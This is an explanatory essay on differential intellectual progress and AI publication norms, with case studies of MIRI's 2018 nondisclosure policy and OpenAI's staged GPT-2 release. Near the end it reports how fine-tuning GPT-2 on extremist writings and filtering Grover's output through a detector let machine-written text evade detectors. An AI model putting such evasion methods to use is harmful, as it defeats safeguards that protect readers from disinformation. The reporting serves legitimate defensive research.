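# Withholding AI research to let safety get ahead: differential intellectual progress and publication norms

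## What is differential intellectual progress, and how does it argue for withholding research?

Differential intellectual progress means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term in 2012 in a paper on how AI might come to exceed human intelligence. They argued that progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability, so that people develop safe superhuman systems before they develop arbitrary ones. Michael Aird quotes this argument in his 2020 comparison of differential intellectual progress with related ideas, written for the research group Convergence Analysis.

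Some AI researchers have concluded from this principle that if a result could help others build more powerful systems, its discoverers should keep it private or release it slowly. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal, and OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing possible misuse. The principle supports secrecy only when combined with several claims about how research spreads and who uses it, and a person can accept the principle but reject those claims.

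### From technologies to ideas

Differential intellectual progress grew out of a narrower idea, differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be fully effective, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress* page, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

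Muehlhauser and Salamon widened the proposal because they thought a good outcome from AI also depended on solving problems in decision theory (how an agent should choose) and value theory (what is worth wanting). A theorem about rational choice is not a technology in the ordinary sense. Aird therefore treats differential technological development as a special case of differential intellectual progress, and places both in a broader category that includes changes such as the spread of democracy. "Progress" here means any lasting change, good or bad. The EA Forum page notes that these categories have since become less distinct, because Bostrom's later writings use "technology" to include institutions, concepts and ideologies.

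Deciding whether to promote or slow a field takes judgement. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, arguing that it could help reduce other risks, though he acknowledged that it had dangers of its own. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon used a later version of the same principle to argue that AI capability research should not outpace safety research.

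Capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more whatever its effect on safety, can compete with safety research even though a safe AI system also has to be capable. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend), explains that a safe advanced system requires both the know-how to build it and a theory of how to make it safe, while an unsafe one requires only the know-how. Capabilities research therefore always brings the unsafe system closer, but it brings the safe one closer only if the safety theory is developed in time. This reasoning assumes that developers can leave safety out. Where a safety method also makes a product work better, they have their own reasons to include it, and capabilities research favors the unsafe system less.

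### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping results private rests on five premises:

1. Some results advance AI capabilities more than they advance safety.
2. Publishing such a result speeds up its use by others.
3. Withholding it delays that use by a meaningful time.
4. Researchers use the delay for safety work.
5. The costs of withholding to safety work are smaller than the gain from the delay.

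All five are empirical. The value judgement is in the principle itself, which ranks lower risk above the other benefits that faster research might bring. That ranking has limits. Aird gives the example of a technology that carries a tiny risk and would greatly improve the lives of people now alive. Slowing it would count as differential progress but could still be a mistake.

Sorting results by their effect is hard in practice. Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that basic AI research tends to yield general methods with a very wide range of uses. Safety research does too, and its results can be used to build more powerful systems, which is known as capability spillover. A paper's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

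Bostrom thought it plausible that a developer speeds up the field by being more open, since any number of people can use an algorithm at little extra cost. But he expected the effect on overall speed to be modest and gave more weight to the effect on competition. If a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of an advanced system is working, a developer with a year's lead can wait. But if openness has given every rival the same algorithms, a developer who waits may lose the lead to someone less careful. On this account, withholding helps mainly by preserving the leader's freedom to pause, which benefits only a careful developer near the front. A small institute has no such lead, so it can only hope that withholding a theoretical result slows others down.

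Withholding a result delays other groups only until the first of them discovers it independently. Suppose each rival group would need three years on average, works on its own, and has the same chance of success at every moment. With *n* such groups, the expected wait for the first discovery is 36/*n* months, which is three years with one rival and three months with twelve. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why withholding can cause a long delay on an obscure topic and a very short one on a crowded topic. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the time openly released models take to catch up with closed ones at only a few months, although matching a model's performance does not require rediscovering every idea behind it.

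Researchers sometimes conclude from this that publishing a risky paper does no harm, because another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject that excuse and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but it doesn't lengthen the delay that one researcher can achieve by withholding work while everyone else keeps publishing.

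A delay also has to be put to use. Bostrom gave a reason to expect that safety would benefit from one: safety work is likely to be fairly open anyway, so a general increase in openness speeds it up less than the rest of AI. Extra years would also give institutions time to improve. But he also noted that delaying AI would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might help remove, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

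Secrecy hinders safety work largely by shutting out other people. Bostrom suggested that developers can delude themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outside critics might therefore improve safety more than performance. If so, secrecy hinders safety research more than capabilities research, which is the reverse of what differential intellectual progress calls for.

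### Following the principle without secrecy

A funder who pays for more alignment research follows the principle without hiding anything. So does a researcher who switches from a topic that mostly improves performance to one that mostly improves safety. In some cases the principle favours publishing more. Sharing safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, provided it did not reveal too much else.

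Aird tentatively preferred advancing protective work to restricting dangerous work. People like access to knowledge and resist those who limit it, and in his view, attempts to ban lines of research have had mixed success. Restriction can also sacrifice benefits unrelated to the risk. He added that these claims needed more evidence than he had offered. If they hold, withholding research needs a stronger justification than funding protective work does.

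Brian Tomasik's essay *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* makes the broadest case for the open route. Tomasik aims to reduce suffering, and he asks whether people with quite different values could support the same policy. In an arms race, each team has to build something that can win, even if it is much worse than what the team would ideally want and ignores everyone else's wishes. A slower race leaves time to bargain over what AI should be like, and every party can expect to do better from the bargain. To promote this, Tomasik suggests liberal-arts education, cosmopolitan thinking and institutions for cooperation, along with MIRI's more direct work on AI.

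Tomasik also qualifies the argument in two ways. First, more wisdom gives every party more means to pursue its goals, but those goals can conflict. In his example, one Stone Age tribe wants to leave nature untouched and another wants to develop it. If both grow wiser, the first may lose the untouched nature it would have kept by default. Second, cautious people have less chance of shaping the outcome if they slow down to reflect while those racing for breakthroughs keep their pace. This applies directly to withholding research, since Tomasik wanted restraint from everyone, not only from a few conscientious researchers who stop publishing.

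### What a developer can withhold

Shevlane and Dafoe list basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools as things that a team can release or hold back separately, so a developer rarely has to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each item matters most to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use it but not to produce it themselves. The table applies this idea to the main options and adds access to a running system.

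| Item | How others could get it anyway | Whom withholding hinders most |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Discover it independently, or hear it from someone | Strong research groups that were close to finding it |
| The detailed method | Work it out from the idea by experiment | Groups that know the aim but lack the experience |
| Code | Write it again from the paper | Less skilled users |
| Model weights | Train an equivalent model, or steal the file | People without the money for training |
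| Access to a running system | Use a rival's system or an openly released model | Ordinary users, and outside researchers who want to test it |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and modify it. A developer can guard the file that contains them, leaving readers of the accompanying paper to pay for training themselves. Withholding weights therefore hinders people with small budgets most and rich laboratories least. Withholding an insight could matter a great deal because it would mainly hinder rich laboratories, which are best placed to turn the insight into a stronger system. But insights are hard to contain, since a few sentences are enough to pass one on. Bostrom noted that employees and interns who change jobs also carry ideas with them. Neither weights nor insights can be recalled after release, whereas a developer who offers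 only access to a running system can watch how people use it and cut them off.

This contrast matches a distinction in the theory of information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) separates data hazards, where specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen are dangerous, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Weights resemble the pathogen's sequence, while an insight is an idea hazard. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough to set a capable rival to work, so a laboratory that demonstrates an impressive system reveals something important even if it hides the method. Bostrom also described attention hazards, where pointing to a potent possibility causes harm, even if that possibility is already in print. Clumsy secrecy can create this hazard,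 because a rival may infer that anything hidden so carefully must be valuable.

Developers can also choose who sees their work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how companies could show sensitive material to outside evaluators by redacting parts of it, restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, or using non-disclosure agreements. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research in general.

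### Misuse, speed and commercial advantage

People who defend secrecy in AI may have different worries. One is misuse, in which a fraudster or a hostile state obtains a tool and deliberately does harm with it. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard. Shevlane and Dafoe deal almost entirely with misuse, so their tentative finding that publication often helps attackers more than defenders does not settle what to do about capability gains in general. Misuse can be a concern even when a result adds nothing to capability. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people can deliberately misuse alignment methods, though it does not call for halting the research.

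Differential intellectual progress is mainly concerned with the risk that published research will speed up progress towards dangerous systems, which is separate from the risk of misuse. Well-meaning laboratories can read a paper, build stronger systems sooner, and reach the dangerous stage before anyone knows how to control them. Bostrom called this kind of risk a development hazard. Guarding against it is a reason to withhold insights, above all from the most capable and respectable readers, rather than the weights and convenient tools that might be withheld from fraudsters.

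Commercial advantage gives companies a third reason to withhold research, one that would apply even if AI posed no danger. A firm that hides a technique from its rivals but builds it into its own next model is still putting the technique to use. Secrecy may protect the firm's lead, but that helps safety only if the firm later uses the lead to proceed more cautiously. Business reasons can also favour openness. In a message that Willison (2024) reproduced, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that sharing everything could let an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build an unsafe AI, and that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew nearer. In the same passage, he said that sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

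Outsiders cannot tell whether a paper was withheld for safety or for profit. Bostrom, who catalogued information hazards, also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

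## Why did MIRI stop publishing most of its research in 2018, and what followed?

MIRI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, stopped publishing most of its results in 2018, partly because its leaders feared helping others to build more powerful AI, and partly because they thought their researchers would work faster in private. MIRI had no product to protect, so commercial advantage doesn't explain its secrecy. Two years later its leaders gave up on the main private project. MIRI never released the technical details, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether secrecy helped.

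### Deconfusion

When MIRI (2018) announced its policy, it described its aim as "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Nate Soares, the executive director, signed the announcement and gave infinity as an example. At ten he could not understand how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think about it clearly, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He believed that people were still confused in this way about ideas such as "optimization", or "aiming" an AI system at a goal, and that engineers could reach very powerful AI by trial and error without ever resolving the confusion.

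A typical result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Machine-learning researchers had no practical use for it, and Soares didn't expect them to. He valued it because nobody could have written down such a method a few years earlier. Anna Salamon, by then a board member, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result was safe to release, even though it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

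In 2017 MIRI began a line of research that gave it more reason to worry. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program makes many small corrections to a network's internal numbers until the network performs well. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would apply just as broadly but would be much easier to understand and direct. It wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed or convenience, but a general alternative to gradient descent would still have been of obvious interest to capabilities researchers. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI said it would keep its exploratory work private at least until late that year, to avoid bringing advanced AI closer and to spare researchers from having to weigh the risks of publishing each new result.

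### The policy and the case for it

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results found within the institute "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base that decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. It continued to publish some work.

Soares said he was explaining his reasoning, not trying to convince others to copy the decision. He thought most of the research effort inspired by concern about advanced AI already went to outreach and field-building, and that MIRI was better suited to working on the problem directly. Influencing a field requires publishing, but a group that only wants to solve a problem can put it off.

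Soares also doubted that MIRI's early results would be much use to anyone else. He compared MIRI's research at the time to the hundreds of pages of laboratory notes in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those discoveries into a few equations that other people could use. Soares saw little point in pressing MIRI's research on people before someone had distilled it, especially because readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work.

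Waiting would also let MIRI decide later which findings to develop, and whether to share each one with the public, with other closed safety groups or with groups that took security seriously. Soares acknowledged that the later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely they are to waste effort discovering it independently.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

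Soares worried that a successful theory of alignment could also advance AI capabilities. He used two analogies to explain when this would and wouldn't happen.

The harmless case was interval arithmetic. Computers store many numbers only approximately, and small errors can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a quantity lies between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. The user can see how large the error might be, but the calculation runs no faster. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible and encourage capabilities researchers to adopt them.

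Soares worried about insights like probability theory, and thought it much less clear that publishing them would do good. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning. But probability theory doesn't by itself enable anyone to write a program that recognizes cats, and a programmer today can write one without thinking much about probability. Such an insight may look harmless at first and contribute to more powerful systems only years later, through ideas nobody has had yet.

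He didn't think anyone could reliably tell the two cases apart in advance, because that would mean predicting what other ideas an insight might unlock five or ten years later. He therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time, while MIRI found out where its ideas led. But studying an idea in private would only show MIRI where its own researchers took it, and a large laboratory with different aims and far more computing power might take it somewhere else.

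The worry mattered less if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was already close to general intelligence, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence capabilities research. Most of their value would come from applying them directly to deep-learning systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon general intelligence would arrive, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon. Deep learning has advanced very quickly since then, so the danger was probably smaller than it looked in 2018.

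### Thinking behind closed doors

Much of the case for secrecy was that it would help MIRI work faster. Only two of the five reasons Soares listed mention the fear of helping capabilities research, and in both he goes on to discuss how that fear affected MIRI's own work.

He reported that he and his colleagues shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. Because so many ideas about alignment might bear on capabilities, this put a wide area off limits, perhaps including most of the deep insights they were looking for. When MIRI set up retreats or rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. The policy extended this arrangement to the whole institute, so people could discuss an idea with colleagues straight away and ask whether it was dangerous only when someone wanted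 to release it.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI linked to the announcement in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). A commenter, Davidmanheim, recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats in case they give someone the idea. He thought that having to separate what one thinks from what one discusses was a real burden.

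The evidence that closed settings help is weak, though, because it consists of researchers' own impressions, and MIRI offered no comparison of what they produced in open and closed settings. Retreats may also help for reasons other than being closed. MIRI (2020) noted that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of their energy to novelty and limited length.

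Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described a more oppressive kind of secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops with MIRI.) Taylor left before the 2018 announcement, so her account concerns the earlier, partial secrecy. She recalled that researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because an answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She was also discouraged from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion might hasten it. She had a psychotic break in October 2017. In her view, she came to believe that her own thoughts could destroy the world partly because she had been encouraged for more than a year to think that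 a blog post might do so.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that a social circle outside MIRI was the more likely cause, while admitting that he lacked hard evidence for all his points. Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), noting that many readers had taken his comment to discredit her. Their dispute is mainly about the cause of her illness, but the instruction not to ask questions matters here because it undermines the benefit Soares described. Researchers working in private can think aloud only if they can talk to each other.

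Soares also expected privacy to improve concentration, though he didn't consider this a major reason. He pointed out that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, and that many startup founders find it useful to work in secret at first. Ben Pace, another LessWrong commenter, found this persuasive, but thought the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building the field. In 2017, however, MIRI had said that the benefits of writing up results would often outweigh the time it took.

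### The costs MIRI expected

Soares predicted five drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, do less to speed up other groups' work, get less outside feedback, struggle more to raise money, and face the social and practical burden of secrecy. He hoped to offset some of the damage to hiring and wasn't very worried about the loss to other groups. He expected the other three drawbacks in full, but still predicted that MIRI would work significantly faster on balance.

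MIRI hired more slowly than it had planned. It aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019, but in its review of 2018, MIRI (2019) reported three additions and thought the total would most likely be six to eight, despite having run eight recruitment workshops for computer scientists and hosted nine research interns in 2018. The research team had still doubled in two years, according to *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019), an appeal to donors. Secrecy therefore didn't prevent growth. It may have made growth slower or more expensive, but suitable people were scarce anyway.

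Withholding research could also leave future researchers with less to learn from. Donald Hobson pointed out on LessWrong that many future alignment researchers weren't yet in the field, and that someone who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its existing work. He suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

The loss to other groups is harder to measure. A commenter, TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on ways to limit what AI agents do, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, though he thought the policy might still be beneficial. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work, including "Embedded Agency" in 2018, which is about how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. But MIRI kept more of its 2018 research private than Scott Garrabrant, who led this theoretical work, had expected.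 Published progress fell below his forecast in three of the five areas he rated and matched it in the other two. MIRI warned readers not to treat those ratings as a measure of its work as a whole.

The clearest sign that the policy hurt MIRI is the fall in its fundraising, at least among smaller donors. MIRI's end-of-year campaign brought in $2.5 million in 2017, $947,000 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019, when the goal was $1 million. In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), MIRI wrote that several donors had objected to the policy or felt unable to judge the institute without more published research. It listed this as one of eight possible factors and didn't know how much each had contributed. Very high cryptocurrency prices had helped the 2017 campaign, which came after MIRI first announced private research, so some of the later fall would probably have happened anyway.

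MIRI relied on large funders. By December 2020, it had received roughly $6.4 million that year. More than two-thirds of this, $4.38 million, came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including unplanned costs of moving staff during the pandemic, and later put the year's spending at $7.7 million. Secrecy did not leave it short of money overall, but few small nonprofits could count on a funder as large as Open Philanthropy.

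### The main project fails

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios for its 2018 article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI's policy was useful if only because "it generates data for the community" about the consequences.

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the private research he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that progress seemed too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the project. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory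 behind it.

The failure is weak evidence against the prediction that secrecy would speed up the research significantly. Ambitious research usually fails, and the project might have moved even more slowly in public. Soares did not name secrecy as a cause, but two of his three possible explanations were mistakes in execution and flaws in the theory, which outside critics sometimes catch. John_Maxwell had argued in a 2018 LessWrong comment that independent teams were unlikely to all overlook the same fatal flaw, but other teams are much less likely to catch a flaw in work they can't see.

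The outcome also does not show whether MIRI had anything dangerous to withhold. A failed attempt at a new foundation for AI could still have produced ideas useful to capabilities researchers, and only people who have seen the results can tell whether it did. Withholding the results deprived other researchers of an account of what MIRI had tried and where it went wrong, which might have kept them from repeating the same work.

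### Whether the policy ended

MIRI appears never to have formally ended the policy. In December 2020 it said that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default. According to its update at the end of 2024, MIRI was by then already beginning to scale back its alignment research, and in 2023 it began moving into communications and policy. Some technical work continued. In September 2022 Thomas Kwa joined a small team that Soares loosely mentored, as Kwa described in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023).

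In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its pessimism covered the whole field, including groups that published freely, so it wasn't a judgement on secrecy. But the new priority removed one of the main reasons for the 2018 policy, which Soares had justified partly because MIRI wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

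The policy still came up when MIRI (2025) asked the public for money again. One commenter complained that withholding most of its work might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from everyone else. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that people overestimated how much it had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. He wrote that MIRI had adopted "closed-by-default research years ago" for that reason, but that this wasn't why it didn't publish full lists of its outputs and spending. Speaking for himself, he said a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

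MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised about $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant, toward a goal of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this MIRI's strongest fundraising result ever. By then MIRI's best-known output was a bestselling book, and it was publishing proposals for an international agreement. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research, but didn't say whether those results remained private by default.

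## What did OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 withhold, and did it work?

OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for up to nine months in 2019, but published the idea behind the model on the first day. The delay gave outside researchers time to study the model before its full release, and several other developers followed OpenAI's example. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any misuse.

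OpenAI had anticipated such decisions in its 2018 charter. It wrote that it published most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. This is close to applying differential intellectual progress to publishing. MIRI went further and kept much of its safety research private too.

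### What OpenAI published and held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper, the smallest of the model's four versions, and code for generating text with that version. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training data. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, though it made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

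In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first described a staged release in May. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's full report on the episode, give this sequence:

| Month in 2019 | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
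| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. Withholding the weights suited the aim of preventing misuse, since it hinders people who cannot train a model themselves. But it did not keep the main insight from rival laboratories. GPT-2 was a direct enlargement of an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data, and OpenAI wrote that it expected further gains from more data and computing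 power. By August the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

The case therefore rests only partly on differential intellectual progress. OpenAI released warnings, sample texts and a detector before it released the largest models, which fits Bostrom's narrower proposal to develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. But it did not present slower AI progress as a goal. It observed that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole, and apparently saw this as a difficulty. The episode tests whether a delay can help people defend themselves against misuse, but it offers little evidence about whether withholding insights gives alignment researchers more time.

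### What the nine months produced

OpenAI gave four institutions early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text. The standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, but that still gave it a veto over outside research on its own model. Each agreement also took a long time to negotiate, so it would be hard to give many researchers access this way.

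In the early Cornell experiments, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain used articles that a person had picked from a larger batch of GPT-2's output. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles. The experiments therefore show what a propagandist could do by selecting from GPT-2's output, but not how credible that output would be without human selection.

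A follow-up study used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the 1.5-billion model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, and one complained that a story from the 355-million model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none said they thought a machine had written what they read.

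OpenAI took the small gap between its two largest GPT-2 models as a reason to release the largest, but it had already released the other one. A developer who releases models in small enough steps can always find that the next one adds little. The gap between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter models was larger, but it appeared in results from October, two months after OpenAI released the 774-million model.

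Detecting generated text became harder as the models grew. OpenAI's simple detector, which was based on the words and pairs of words in a text, was 88% accurate for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when the models were limited to the 40 most likely candidates for each word. By November OpenAI had built a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model.

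OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. To see why, suppose one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 posts, it will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts will be human-written. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other clues, such as how quickly an account posts.

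The sample texts released in May probably did the most to help defenders, because researchers could train detectors for the largest model on them without having the model. But the Middlebury team showed how easily an attacker might evade a detector. The team trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writings. The resulting models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary, and an existing detector caught far less of their output than of ordinary GPT-2 text.

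OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse and no sign that anyone was writing code to carry it out. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI acknowledged that this method would probably miss skilled criminals and governments. It also said it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

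### Other people build their own

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 in about a week, using a cluster of specialized chips more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He put his code online and planned to publish the full model, but decided against publishing the model after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum* he acknowledged that his model performed significantly worse than GPT-2, although it matched the original in most technical details.

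In August, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to reproduce. If their model was about as good as the original, OpenAI had kept this capability from the public for six months rather than nine.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 in some form, but said it was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts" because other organizations treated their unreleased systems as private and it often didn't know whom to ask. Before the February announcement, it had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, so it had to choose a delay without that information. By November other developers had released larger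 models, and OpenAI said it was completing the remaining stages to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

### The critics and the replies

Many specialists suspected a publicity stunt. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, with some calling the model nothing special and seeing no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, disputed this in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He pointed to a test in which a program must use a long passage to guess a word. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on a measure of uncertainty where lower is better, compared with a previous record of 99 and about 1 or 2 for people. Zelikman accepted that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power, not a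 new algorithm.

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. Press coverage was less careful, and The Next Web was still calling GPT-2 the "scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release" in November. OpenAI believed that media attention had prompted the talk of misuse it found on forums, an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

Other critics said that OpenAI was obstructing research. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's code and check each other's claims. He feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. The partnerships addressed the concern about obstructing research for only four institutions. But the delay did not stop useful work altogether, since people had already used the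 released models for tasks such as completing code and correcting grammar.

Zhang also thought withholding was futile, since someone would replicate any discovery within years, if not months. He argued that the best defence against deceptive technology is for everyone to know about it. Photoshop, he said, does little harm because people know photographs can be faked. Zelikman agreed that a copy would probably appear within months and that governments and large companies could build their own. He still favoured withholding because it put pressure on lawmakers to act and let the field practise on a case where mistakes would not do much harm. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

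The delay could hinder only less skilled abusers, and the ones OpenAI observed probably could not have done much with GPT-2 anyway. This weakens the case for the delay, though better tools might later have let them use the model.

The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether the staged release worked. OpenAI would have seen little misuse if the delay had given people time to prepare for a dangerous model, but also if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous or if the serious abusers had worked out of sight. A better test would be whether misuse rose after the full release, but OpenAI published its final findings on the day of that release. It still had no strong evidence of misuse more than two months after the Brown students released their model, which suggests that secrecy was not the main thing stopping abusers.

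The staged release influenced other developers. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first withheld the larger versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and the company Hugging Face kept some models private. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later joined the AI company Anthropic, reflected on the decision in a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He observed that someone can be right about what will happen and still misjudge when. By then, Willison noted, training a comparable model from scratch cost around $20.

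### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI took the term "responsible disclosure" from the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that such delays often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was misleading and proposed a framework for judging whether publication would help attackers or defenders more.

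Publication helps attackers most if they are in the "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but unlikely to discover it themselves or hear it from each other. Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too. Grover's developers ran its fake articles through a detector and kept the ones that passed. They found that these articles were harder to detect later, unless the detector was then trained on many of them.

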